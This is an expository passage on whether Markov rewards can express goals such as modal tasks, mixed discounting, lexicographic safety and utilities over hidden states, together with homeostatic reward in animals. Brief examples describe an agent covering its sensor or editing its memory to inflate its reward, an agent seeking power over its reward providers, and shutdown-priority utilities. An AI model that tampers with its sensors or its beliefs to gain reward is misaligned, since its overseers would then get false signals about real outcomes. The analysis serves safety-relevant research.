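For a single building whose layout the designer knows, an ordinary reward is enough, because the designer can list the rooms from which there is no way back and penalize the robot for entering them. But suppose two buildings have the same rooms, and in one of them a door locks behind the robot. Going through that door is a mistake in that building and harmless in the other, so no single reward is right for both. Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true of every modal task whose ranking of policies depends on how the environment works. Abel and colleagues similarly show that some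 of their own kinds of task have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate find it unsatisfactory to use a separate reward for each environment, because reinforcement learning is meant to let designers set tasks in environments they don't fully know. They also want modal tasks for a practical reason: a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world should avoid states from which an accident could easily happen, not just accidents, because the simulator may understate the danger.

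The theorem of Bowling and colleagues doesn't cover these goals because it assumes that preferences concern histories. A robot could walk through the same rooms in the same order in both buildings and be trapped in only one of them. The usual learning methods can still help. Skalse and Abate sketch, but have not tested, a scheme in which the robot learns a second value function for the task of getting back to the start, with a discount factor close to 1. The robot then shrinks its ordinary reward towards zero wherever that second value is low. The reward changes as the robot learns the layout, so the designer doesn't have to list the traps.

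### Work and play

A weighted sum of objectives can have no Markovian reward function when the objectives have different discount factors, although Harsanyi's theorem might suggest otherwise. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and a day of play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The procrastinator adds the two discounted totals.

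| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1.00$ |
| Work forever | $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3.00$ |
| Play today, then work forever | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.20$ |
| Play for two days, then work forever | $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 \times 3 = 3.18$ |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the procrastinator plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

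No constant discount factor describes the combined preference. Receiving both rewards on the same day is worth 0.8 if that day is today, 0.52 if it is tomorrow and 0.368 if it is the day after. The value falls by 35% over the first day of delay and by about 29% over the second. As the delay grows, the daily loss approaches 10%, because almost all the remaining value comes from work.

Suppose each objective satisfies the vNM axioms and is dynamically consistent, meaning that it ranks plans for tomorrow the same way today and tomorrow. Pitis proves that objectives with different discount factors generally cannot be combined into a preference that has both properties and is indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Take two plans for tomorrow that are equally good for play but differ by $d$ for work. If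 work has weight $w$, the combined values differ by $w\,d$ tomorrow and by $0.9\,w\,d$ today, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9. Two plans that differ only for play show in the same way that it must be 0.5. If the discount factors were equal, there would be no conflict.

Letting the weights change with time solves this. After one day, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, while playing one more day first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so the procrastinator now goes to work as planned. The state needs only one extra number for each objective.

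This keeps the agent consistent by applying the first day's preferences forever, which Pitis finds hard to accept if the agent's tastes change or if later days belong to other people. As a compromise, Pitis lets the influence of earlier weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to enjoy playing once every ten days. With a fading factor of 0.98 per day, it plays once, works for 50 days and then settles into playing every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200.

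### What a task has to specify

Whether these goals count against the reward hypothesis depends on what Alice needs the reward to represent. The table applies when the state is not enlarged, the discount factor is constant, and policies depend only on the current state.

| Goal | Picks out one best policy | Ranks all policies | Ranks histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act differently in the two rooms | Yes | No | No |
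| Raise the lower of two expected totals | Yes, if some best policy doesn't randomize | No | Does not apply, as the goal concerns averages over histories |
| Stay able to return to the start | Yes, in a known building | Yes, in a known building | Yes, in a known building |
| Add up work and play | No, as the best plan needs memory | Yes | No |

The procrastinator's row has only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state chooses work with the same probability $x$ each day, and its value is $3x + (1-x)$. A reward of 1 for work and 0 for play ranks all such policies correctly. The same reward fails for histories. Playing today and then working forever beats working forever, but adding a day of play before both reverses the order, because playing for two days and then working is worth 3.18, while playing for one day and then working is worth 3.20. This reversal violates temporal indifference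 whatever the discount.

Skalse and Abate argue for judging a reward by its whole ranking of policies, because no one can expect to find the best policy in a complex environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including temporal logic, average reward and rewards that depend on the state of a finite-state machine. They argue that none of the 17 is both straightforward to optimize and able to express most of what the others can. A designer who finds Markov rewards too limited therefore has no obvious general replacement.

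Bowling and colleagues prefer to define goals in terms of histories. They argue that if a goal is just a list of good policies, an intelligent agent has little to do except carry out the list, whereas if a goal is about histories, the agent has to work out which behaviour achieves it. This is a good reason to ignore what a policy would do in unreachable rooms, but it is less convincing as an argument against modal tasks, where the robot still has to work out which doors are traps.

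### Which axiom should give way

Continuity seems the easiest of the four vNM axioms to give up. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that puts safety before everything else, and its preferences violate continuity. It prefers a policy that is safe with probability 0.95 and earns 1 to one that is safe with probability 0.94 and earns a million.

No single reward can represent a lexicographic goal, but much of the theory of reinforcement learning still applies. If the multipliers on each objective's own future are below 1, there is a policy that is best from every starting point, doesn't randomize, and depends only on the current state. With constrained goals, the best policy may have to randomize and can change with the starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which constrained goals violate and lexicographic ones do not.

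Strict priorities are difficult to use because exact ties are rare. Almost everything a robot does changes the probability of a disaster at least slightly, so an agent that put safety strictly first would hardly ever consider its second objective. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals are appropriate only where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

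One proposed case is an instruction to shut down. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a robot whose utility adds a term for its task to a term for obeying the instruction. A valuable enough task outweighs the second term, however large that term is. They therefore give the instruction strict priority, and make the preference for shutting down depend on whether the person has asked for it, so the robot has no reason to cause its own shutdown. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no multiple of the smaller quantity adds up to the larger.

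Without completeness, the agent may have no ranking to represent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable. Even a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. A reward function puts everything on one scale, so writing one assumes that such comparisons have answers. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers should know they are ruling out incomparable values, not that they should abandon rewards.

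Incomparability differs from indifference, though the two are easily confused. If one of two jobs adds a small bonus, someone who was indifferent between them will take it, but someone who can't compare them may be just as torn as before. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the difference matters when a machine learns what people want from their choices, as language models do when developers ask people to pick the better of two answers. A person choosing between answers they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes complete preferences would classify this as irrational, which gives it less reason to defer to the person. A machine that allows for incomparable options can treat the inconsistency as a sign that the person has no settled preference, and leave the decision to them.

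## The case that utility belongs to hidden states of the world

People often care about things they will never observe. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice doesn't see the result when it happens and may never find out, but she wants that person to live either way.

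If goals are like this, utility depends on the actual state of the world, whereas a reward can depend only on what somebody observes. Defenders of this view accept that a reward can often serve in place of a utility function. But the reward is then based on beliefs about hidden states, so it is only as reliable as those beliefs.

### When the agent can see the state

In chess, only the result matters, not the moves that led to it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe such goals with an axiom called path-obliviousness, which is stronger than additivity. Suppose an agent compares two lotteries. With probability $p$, the first leads to $L$ and the second to $M$, where $L$ and $M$ start from the same state. The rest of each lottery can be anything. The axiom requires the agent's preference to stay the same if we replace $L$ with $\tilde L$ and $M$ with $\tilde M$, and leave $p$ and the rest of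 each lottery unchanged. Here $\tilde L$ and $\tilde M$ both start from some other state, but $\tilde L$ gives the same probabilities of final states as $L$, and $\tilde M$ the same as $M$.

It follows that any two routes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ between the same two states are equally good. Let $L$ and $\tilde M$ be $\tau_1$, let $M$ and $\tilde L$ be $\tau_2$, and let the two lotteries be otherwise identical. With independence, the axiom makes $\tau_1$ at least as good as $\tau_2$ exactly when $\tau_2$ is at least as good as $\tau_1$, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

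One number for each state is then enough to represent the preferences. Pick a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others, give it the number 0, and let $\phi(s)$ be the utility of any route from there to $s$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call $\phi$ a potential function and prove that a trajectory $\tau$ from $s$ to $s'$ has utility

$$u(\tau) = \phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The reward for a single step is the change in potential. Suppose a cleaning robot's potential is 1 when the room is clean and 0 when it is dirty. The robot gets +1 for cleaning the room, −1 for making a mess and 0 for everything else. If it cleans, makes a mess and cleans again, its total is 1, the same as if it had cleaned once. Without the −1, it could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly dirtying and cleaning the room.

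Adding 5 to every potential changes none of the rewards, because the 5 cancels. So a potential, like a vNM utility function, is defined only up to a positive scale and an added constant. Adding a constant to the rewards themselves, however, can change the best policy. For goals of this kind, saying that the agent values states is equivalent to saying that it collects rewards.

### Hiding the state

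Armstrong (2018), in *Utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, considers an agent that can't see the state. Here a reward function assigns a number to each history of actions and observations, while a utility function assigns a number to each world, which is a complete description of everything that happens, including the agent's own history. Many worlds can contain the same history. An agent with a utility function still has to choose its actions based on its history, because its observations are its only information from outside.

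A utility over worlds can also express goals that a potential can't, because a world includes its past. One reader of Armstrong's post describes two worlds, the second with happier people. Killing everyone in the first and replacing them with the people in the second seems very bad. A potential that depended only on who is alive now would rate this as an improvement, but a utility over worlds can take the killing into account.

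Suppose first that the agent knows it will take exactly $n$ steps. Going from reward to utility is easy: the utility of a world is the sum of the rewards along the history it contains. In the other direction, choose any policy as a reference, and let $V(h)$ be the expected utility given the history $h$ if the agent follows the reference policy from then on. The reward for step $m$ is the change in this expectation,

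$$R(h_m) = V(h_m) - V(h_{m-1}),$$

where $h_m$ is the history up to step $m$. For the first step the reward is simply $V(h_1)$. When we add up the rewards, everything cancels except $V(h_n)$. No actions remain at that point, so $V(h_n)$ is the expected utility given the complete history, whatever the reference policy was. Its average over the histories that a policy produces is the expected utility of that policy. An agent that maximizes these rewards therefore makes the same choices as one that maximizes the utility.

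Bowling and colleagues also define reward as a change in utility, but their agent assigns utilities directly to histories, whereas here the utility of a history is an average over all the worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Many other rewards would work equally well. For example, the agent could receive the whole amount at the last step, or receive an extra 5 at one step and lose it at the next.

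### A room and a sensor

Suppose utility is 1 if a room is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The room is clean with probability one half, and a sensor gives the right reading 90% of the time. It correctly reads "clean" in 45% of cases and wrongly reads "clean" in another 5%, so after that reading the room is clean with probability $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$. After a reading of "dirty", the room is clean with probability 0.1.

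A reward equal to the expected utility given the history is therefore 0.9 after "clean" and 0.1 after "dirty". While the sensor works normally, a designer could attach these numbers to the readings themselves and get the same rewards. Now suppose the agent covers the sensor with a picture of a clean room, so that it always reads "clean". The reward based on the history is then 0.5, because the history includes the covering, which makes the reading worthless as evidence. The reward based on the latest reading alone is still 0.9.

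The agent may also clean the room. Doing so subtracts 0.2 from the result, and the sensor then takes a new reading. The table gives the average results with this deduction included.

| What the agent does | Expected utility, and reward on the history | Reward on the latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sensor and do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cover the sensor and do nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Clean only if the sensor reads "dirty" | 0.85 | 0.76 |

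An agent rewarded on the history reads the sensor and cleans when necessary, while an agent rewarded on the latest reading covers the sensor and leaves the room as it is.

### Reward as expected utility under current beliefs

The standard model for problems like this is a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may depend on the state, instead of the state itself. The agent keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each state given everything it has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

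$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

If the hidden state has the reward $R(s,a)$, the belief-based reward is its average,

$$\bar R(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a).$$

Kosoy notes that this replacement does not change any policy's expected utility, for any constant discount factor. The belief can also serve as the state of an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation applies again.

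Rewarding an agent for believing that things are going well works because an agent that updates correctly can't expect to become more optimistic just by looking. Reading the sensor moves its belief that the room is clean to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5, and the agent can raise that average only by cleaning the room.

Other rewards on beliefs lack this property. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at least 90% sure of the answer, whichever answer that is. Reading the sensor then raises its reward from 0 to 1, although the room hasn't changed. This reward is sensible for a diagnostician, but no utility over the state of the room could produce it.

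A belief-based reward also needs memory. Suppose the agent reads the sensor twice and the errors are independent. After two readings of "clean" the probability that the room is clean is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988, and after one reading of each kind it is 0.5. Measured from the initial 0.5, "clean" has a utility of 0.4, "dirty" −0.4, "clean, clean" 0.488 and "clean, dirty" 0. A Markov reward on readings would require

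$$0.488 = 0.4 + 0.4\,\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 = 0.4 - 0.4\,\gamma.$$

The first equation gives a discount of about 0.22 and the second gives 1, so this goal violates the temporal indifference axiom when it is defined over readings, even though it is very simple when defined over the room. Including the current belief, which here is a single number, in the state solves the problem.

### What the construction assumes

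The belief-based reward assumes a fixed prior. If the prior probability that the room was clean had been 0.9, a reading of "dirty" would lower it to 0.5, and the reward for that reading would be 0.5 instead of 0.1. Two agents with the same utility function but different priors need different rewards. Using a better sensor also changes the rewards but not the utility. Utility separates what the agent wants from what it believes, while a reward on histories mixes the two, and this is probably the best argument for starting with utility. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories without any reference to the environment, and a goal about a hidden state doesn't fit that definition until someone has specified the agent's beliefs.

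The construction also assumes correct updating. Armstrong says that the equivalence holds only for logically omniscient agents, which know every consequence of what they know. A real agent might have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to finish the calculation, for example if a safe contains money only when a certain enormous number is prime. Errors in the intermediate estimates do no harm by themselves, because those estimates cancel in the sum of rewards, but the last estimate remains. An agent whose rewards come from its own faulty estimates will therefore favour policies that lead it to overestimate its success.

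Memory loss has the same effect. If the agent forgets that it covered the sensor, it will believe with probability 0.9 that the room is clean. A reply under Armstrong's post points out that only an agent that wants to maximize its future belief would gain from editing its memory. An agent that wants to maximize expected utility judges a plan to forget by its present beliefs, and it knows that forgetting will not make the room any cleaner.

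Finally, the set of states must stay fixed. The calculation divides rooms into clean and dirty, and it gives no guidance if the agent later decides this is the wrong way to describe them.

### When the agent never finds out

Even an agent that meets all these conditions may be unable to learn. Suppose one of two buttons saves a distant life each time the agent presses it, and nothing the agent ever observes depends on which button it is. The belief-based reward is one half for each press of either button. Both buttons are equally good by that standard, but someone who knew the right button would save twice as many lives on average.

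Kosoy uses a problem of this form to show that the belief-based reward preserves expected utility but not regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent achieves and what an agent that knew the true environment from the start would achieve. Measured in lives, the regret is one half per press, but measured in the belief-based reward it is zero, because the informed agent also gets one half for each press. Researchers often judge learning algorithms by their regret, so replacing the hidden reward with its expected value can make a problem look solved when no algorithm can solve it.

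Kosoy's remedy is to let the reward depend only on differences that some observation could reveal. For any such reward, the agent could carry out an experiment whose average result equals the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see every ball, so it observes the state but not the reward, and it can learn the reward by weighing a few balls. Experiments can also do damage. In another of Kosoy's examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a box, and opening the shutter to look causes the machinery to ruin them. The agent has to check occasionally and leave the shutter closed the rest of the time.

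Another way around the problem is to have someone who sees more than the agent supply the reward. Bowling and colleagues allow for this in the designer's version of their theorem, where the designer may observe everything the agent observes and more. If the designer walks into the room and gives a reward of 1 when the room is clean, the agent gains nothing by covering its sensor. However, the designer may not see dirt under the carpet. If they care about that dirt too, their own history of observations is only evidence about whether the room is as they want it.

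### Goals that no finite history can settle

A known last step lets the rewards catch up with the utility in the end. Without one, Armstrong shows that the equivalence holds fully in only one direction. Every bounded reward with a discount factor below 1 has a matching bounded utility, the discounted sum of the rewards along the history. To go from utility to reward, we divide by the discount so that it cancels later:

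$$R(h_m) = \gamma^{-(m-1)}\,\big[V(h_m) - V(h_{m-1})\big].$$

Armstrong proves that this works if the utility "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that the agent's choices after step $m$ can change the expected utility only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

His counterexample is a utility function that equals 1 if the agent takes action $a$ forever and 0 if it ever takes $b$. Suppose the reference policy always takes $b$. Then the expected utility under that policy is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer $a$.

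The construction partly works if the reference policy is instead always to take $a$. The agent then gets 1 for taking $a$ at the first step, and a penalty of $\gamma^{-(m-1)}$ if it first takes $b$ at a later step $m$. Discounting reduces this penalty to exactly 1, so the totals match the utility. But the undiscounted penalty grows without limit as $m$ increases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 38,000 after a hundred steps.

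No bounded reward with a fixed discount below 1 can match this utility. When rewards are bounded, what happens after step $m$ adds less and less to the return as $m$ grows, so the return from first taking $b$ at step $m$ must approach the return from never taking it. But the utility is 0 for every $m$ and 1 for never taking $b$, so it stays at 0 instead of approaching 1. A reward of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ makes it optimal to take $a$ forever, but it also gives a higher return for a late $b$ than an early one, whereas the utility is 0 for both.

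A utility can satisfy Armstrong's condition and still need unbounded rewards. Suppose taking $a$ at step $i$ adds a weight of $0.9^i$ to the utility, and the discount factor is 0.5. The reward for $a$ then grows in proportion to $(0.9/0.5)^i$, which is about 357 by step 10. (Armstrong's post reverses the condition for this growth, but its formula shows that the rewards grow when the weights fall more slowly than the discount.) A designer could avoid this by choosing a discount factor of 0.9. If the weights are $1/i^2$, however, the rewards grow without limit for every constant discount factor below 1.

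Two other examples have the same structure as Armstrong's counterexample. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, considers an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the utility depend on when the agent acts.

| Example | Utility if the agent first acts at step $t$ | Utility if it never acts | Best policy |
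| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong, where acting means taking $b$ | 0 | 1 | Never act |
| Demski | 10 | −10 | Act at any time |
| Wyeth and Hutter | $1 - 1/t$ | 0 | None, as waiting one more step is always better |

In each case the utility jumps at infinity, meaning that acting very late isn't close in value to never acting. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such jumps with a continuity condition that requires two histories to have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition. The first two rows show that one can also exist without continuity.

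These examples count more against discounting than against reward. Each of the three utilities can be written as a sum of bounded, undiscounted rewards, provided the reward can depend on whether the agent has acted before. For Armstrong's utility, the agent starts with 1 and loses 1 the first time it takes $b$. For Demski's, it starts with −10 and gains 20 the first time it presses the button. Wyeth and Hutter already state their example as an undiscounted reward. Without discounting, though, the designer loses the guarantee that a best policy exists.

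Armstrong thinks utility functions are most useful when we know which outcomes are ideal and need an agent that reaches them, and reward functions are most useful when we know which moves are good but not necessarily which outcomes are best. This fits poorly with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces. Armstrong's distinction is a better description of how people often use rewards than of what rewards can express.

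### Which description of the world

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most of what people value is hidden. People infer trees, cars and other people from the light and vibrations that their eyes and ears detect. Someone who wants others to be happy cares about more than their smiles, which could be grimaces. They may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. They may even value the happiness of people they have never thought about. Nobody could calculate such a utility in full, but to choose well, a person only has to know how it changes with the things that their actions affect.

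In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. In one world a genocide is happening in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If they give low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may conclude that they prefer killings to go unreported. The person wanted the AI to learn what makes a world good, but it has learned about their estimates of how good each world is.

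Defining utility over complete physical states of the world would avoid this mistake but raise another problem. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and some of what they value may not exist. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing they are. If there are no ghosts, no physical state of the world counts as success or failure.

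The variables that people value therefore belong to their own models of the world. The belief-based reward needs a probability for each of these variables, and only the person's own model is sure to provide one. An AI that uses the person's model will share its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost. The difficulty is less severe for many concepts. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would recognize trees, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. In the case of ghosts, it may well be right that the person should decide what to care about once they learn the truth, but that means revising the utility function, and Armstrong's theorems assume a fixed one.

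The choice of variables may also express values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values lie both in how they divide up the possibilities and in the rewards they attach to them. Someone who has abandoned a religion with dietary laws might still plan lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. She might choose a different lunch if she asked instead whether to have something spicy. Similarly, a designer who describes rooms only as clean or dirty has already decided that their temperature doesn't matter.

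### Utility without complete worlds

Demski rejects a view he calls reductive utility and concludes that we should stop defining utility over complete worlds. According to reductive utility, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent has a utility for each world, and a computer could calculate that utility to any accuracy. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a method for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. The button example violates the requirement that utility be computable. A program that searches an endless list of days for the first press will run forever if the button is never pressed, so it never assigns −10.

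His alternative is a version of expected utility theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It assigns probabilities and utilities to events, which are things the agent can think about, such as "the room is clean" or "the sensor reads clean". If $X$ and $Y$ can't both happen, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

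The event "the sensor reads clean" consists of a correct reading, with probability 0.45 and utility 1, and a mistaken one, with probability 0.05 and utility 0. Its utility is $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$, the same as the belief-based reward. In the usual theory this number is an average of the utilities of worlds, but the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can assign it to the event directly, because every event might divide into more detailed events and there need not be any complete worlds.

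Broome, who proved Harsanyi's theorem about group preferences within the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, calls that theory "radically different" from Leonard Savage's standard one. Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker assigned both to the same events.

The button then causes no trouble. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2 and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing it. Its expected utility is $\tfrac12 \times 10 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 0$. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days it falls to −6. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once, without examining an infinite future.

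A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay agrees that the choice of description is a real problem but finds the solution incomplete, because it doesn't explain what language the events are in or how their utilities change as the agent learns. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate. The first objection seems stronger. Under the theory, a person who believes in ghosts can assign a utility to "the ghosts are happy", but there is no rule for what happens to that utility when the person stops believing in them.

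### Histories that stop

Wyeth and Hutter keep utility functions but define them over histories. They start from AIXI, Hutter's 2000 mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns weight to every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program can express, with more weight on simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards. They replace this sum with any continuous utility function over histories, partly because an agent that maximizes an external reward might seek power over the people who provide it.

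Some of the programs stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers often treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it could just as well represent ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death.

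The difference can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weight on the reward at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$2 \times \big(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\big) = \tfrac23,$$

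so action 1 is better. If an ending means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter's rule assumes the worst continuation that is possible. Every reward in this environment is at least 1, so the agent counts 1 for each missing step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and it becomes the better choice. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, since the worst continuation then adds nothing, just like death.

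A designer who uses a utility function has to decide what an unfinished history is worth. This question is easy to overlook with rewards, because the sum stops when the history does. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet, which will destroy it. If rewards depend only on differences that the robot could observe, and a destroyed robot observes nothing, then every outcome in which the robot is destroyed has the same reward, whether or not the person survives. With a utility function over unfinished histories, the designer can instead set the utility of a history that ends with the robot in the bullet's path equal to the probability that the person then escapes, even though the robot will never be able to check whether the person did.

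## The case that reward is computed inside the organism

Water is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and very little to one that has just drunk its fill. Many psychologists and neuroscientists conclude that events in the world, such as the taste of water, have only the worth that the organism assigns them. On this view, the most important hidden state is the condition of the animal's body.

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, describe a "reward paradox" that arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to explain animal behavior. A program learning a video game receives its score as a number, separately from its observations. Animals have no obvious channel for reward apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is another observation, whose value the animal has to work out. Sutton and Barto could accept most of this, because they count even hardware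 inside the body as part of the agent's environment. But they take the reward function as given, whereas Juechems and Summerfield want to explain it.

### Drive reduction

Behaviourists often defined a reinforcer as anything that makes an animal repeat the behaviour that came before it. This definition can be criticised as circular: food reinforces lever pressing because rats press more for it, and rats press more for it because it reinforces. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, state the problem more generally: animals seek reward, and reward is whatever animals seek. The definition allows some predictions, since something that reinforces pressing a lever will probably also reinforce pulling a chain. But it doesn't explain why water is a reinforcer, or why it stops being one after a long drink.

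The psychologist Clark Hull proposed his drive-reduction theory in 1943. In this theory, an animal has a need when its body departs from its best condition, for example by losing water. The need produces a drive, and an event is rewarding if it reduces the drive. A physiologist can measure how much water an animal has lost without watching what it does next, so the theory isn't circular and can turn out to be wrong.

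Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it didn't easily explain some well-known facts. Animals often eat and drink before they are short of anything. People work for money, which doesn't reduce any bodily need by itself. Food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it meets the need for food as well as a meal does.

### Reward as a drop in drive

Keramati and Gutkin combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of the quantities it regulates, such as water, glucose and temperature, $H = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$. Each has a best level $h_i^*$, and together these levels form the set point. The drive measures how far the body is from its set point, and the reward for an outcome that changes the body by $K$ is the drop in drive:

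$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

When $m = n = 2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to match how animals behave.

If $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and only water is short, the drive is the square of the water deficit. The table shows what one unit of water is worth.

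| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink becomes less rewarding as the animal's thirst fades, and the last one is a punishment because it takes the animal past its set point. Under the formula, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If an animal that is short of 3 units of water is also short of 4 units of food, one drink lowers its drive from about 18.4 to 16.5, so the reward is only 1.9 instead of the 5 it would be without hunger. Real needs interfere in this way too. Hunger, for example, suppresses sexual behaviour.

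The drive with a minus sign is a potential function, defined over the state of the body instead of the state of the world, and each reward is a difference of potentials. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviation from the set point. Write $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$, and suppose that the animal eventually reaches the set point, where the drive is 0. The discounted sum of rewards is

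$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \cdots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \cdots\big).$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, and $1 - \gamma$ is positive, so the behaviour that earns the most reward is the one with the least deviation. Here are three routes to the set point for an animal that starts with a drive of 9, when $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Drive over time | Rewards | Discounted reward | Discounted deviation |
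| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 0 | 0, 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 9, 16, 0 | −7, 16 | 7.4 | 16 |

In every row the discounted reward is 9 minus a tenth of the discounted deviation. Without discounting, all three routes would earn 9, and the animal would have no reason to avoid getting thirstier first. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount the future, since an animal that didn't could drift dangerously far from its set point.

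That explanation depends on how they define reward. Their reward splits into two parts,

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = -(1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1} + \big[D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}\big],$$

and the discounted sum of the bracketed terms is always $D_0$, whatever the animal does. (Adding a term like this to a reward is known as reward shaping, and it never changes the best policy.) What remains is a penalty proportional to the drive. An animal that received this kind of penalty directly would want to reach its set point quickly even without discounting, since the undiscounted deviations in the table are also 0, 9 and 16. So the argument shows that an animal rewarded for drops in drive needs to discount, but not that staying healthy requires it.

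### Acting early and judging by taste

The model handles two of Hull's problems by letting the animal learn. Money and a light that predicts food both acquire value through the usual learning process, although neither reduces a drive itself.

The model also explains why an animal would disturb its own body before an expected change. Suppose a signal warns an animal that its temperature will soon fall by two degrees. If it does nothing, its deviation is 0 now and 2 later. If it warms itself by one degree first, it is one degree too warm now and one degree too cold later. With drive as the square of the deviation and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted drive is $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ if it does nothing and $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ if it warms up. Warming up is therefore better, even though its immediate reward is −1.

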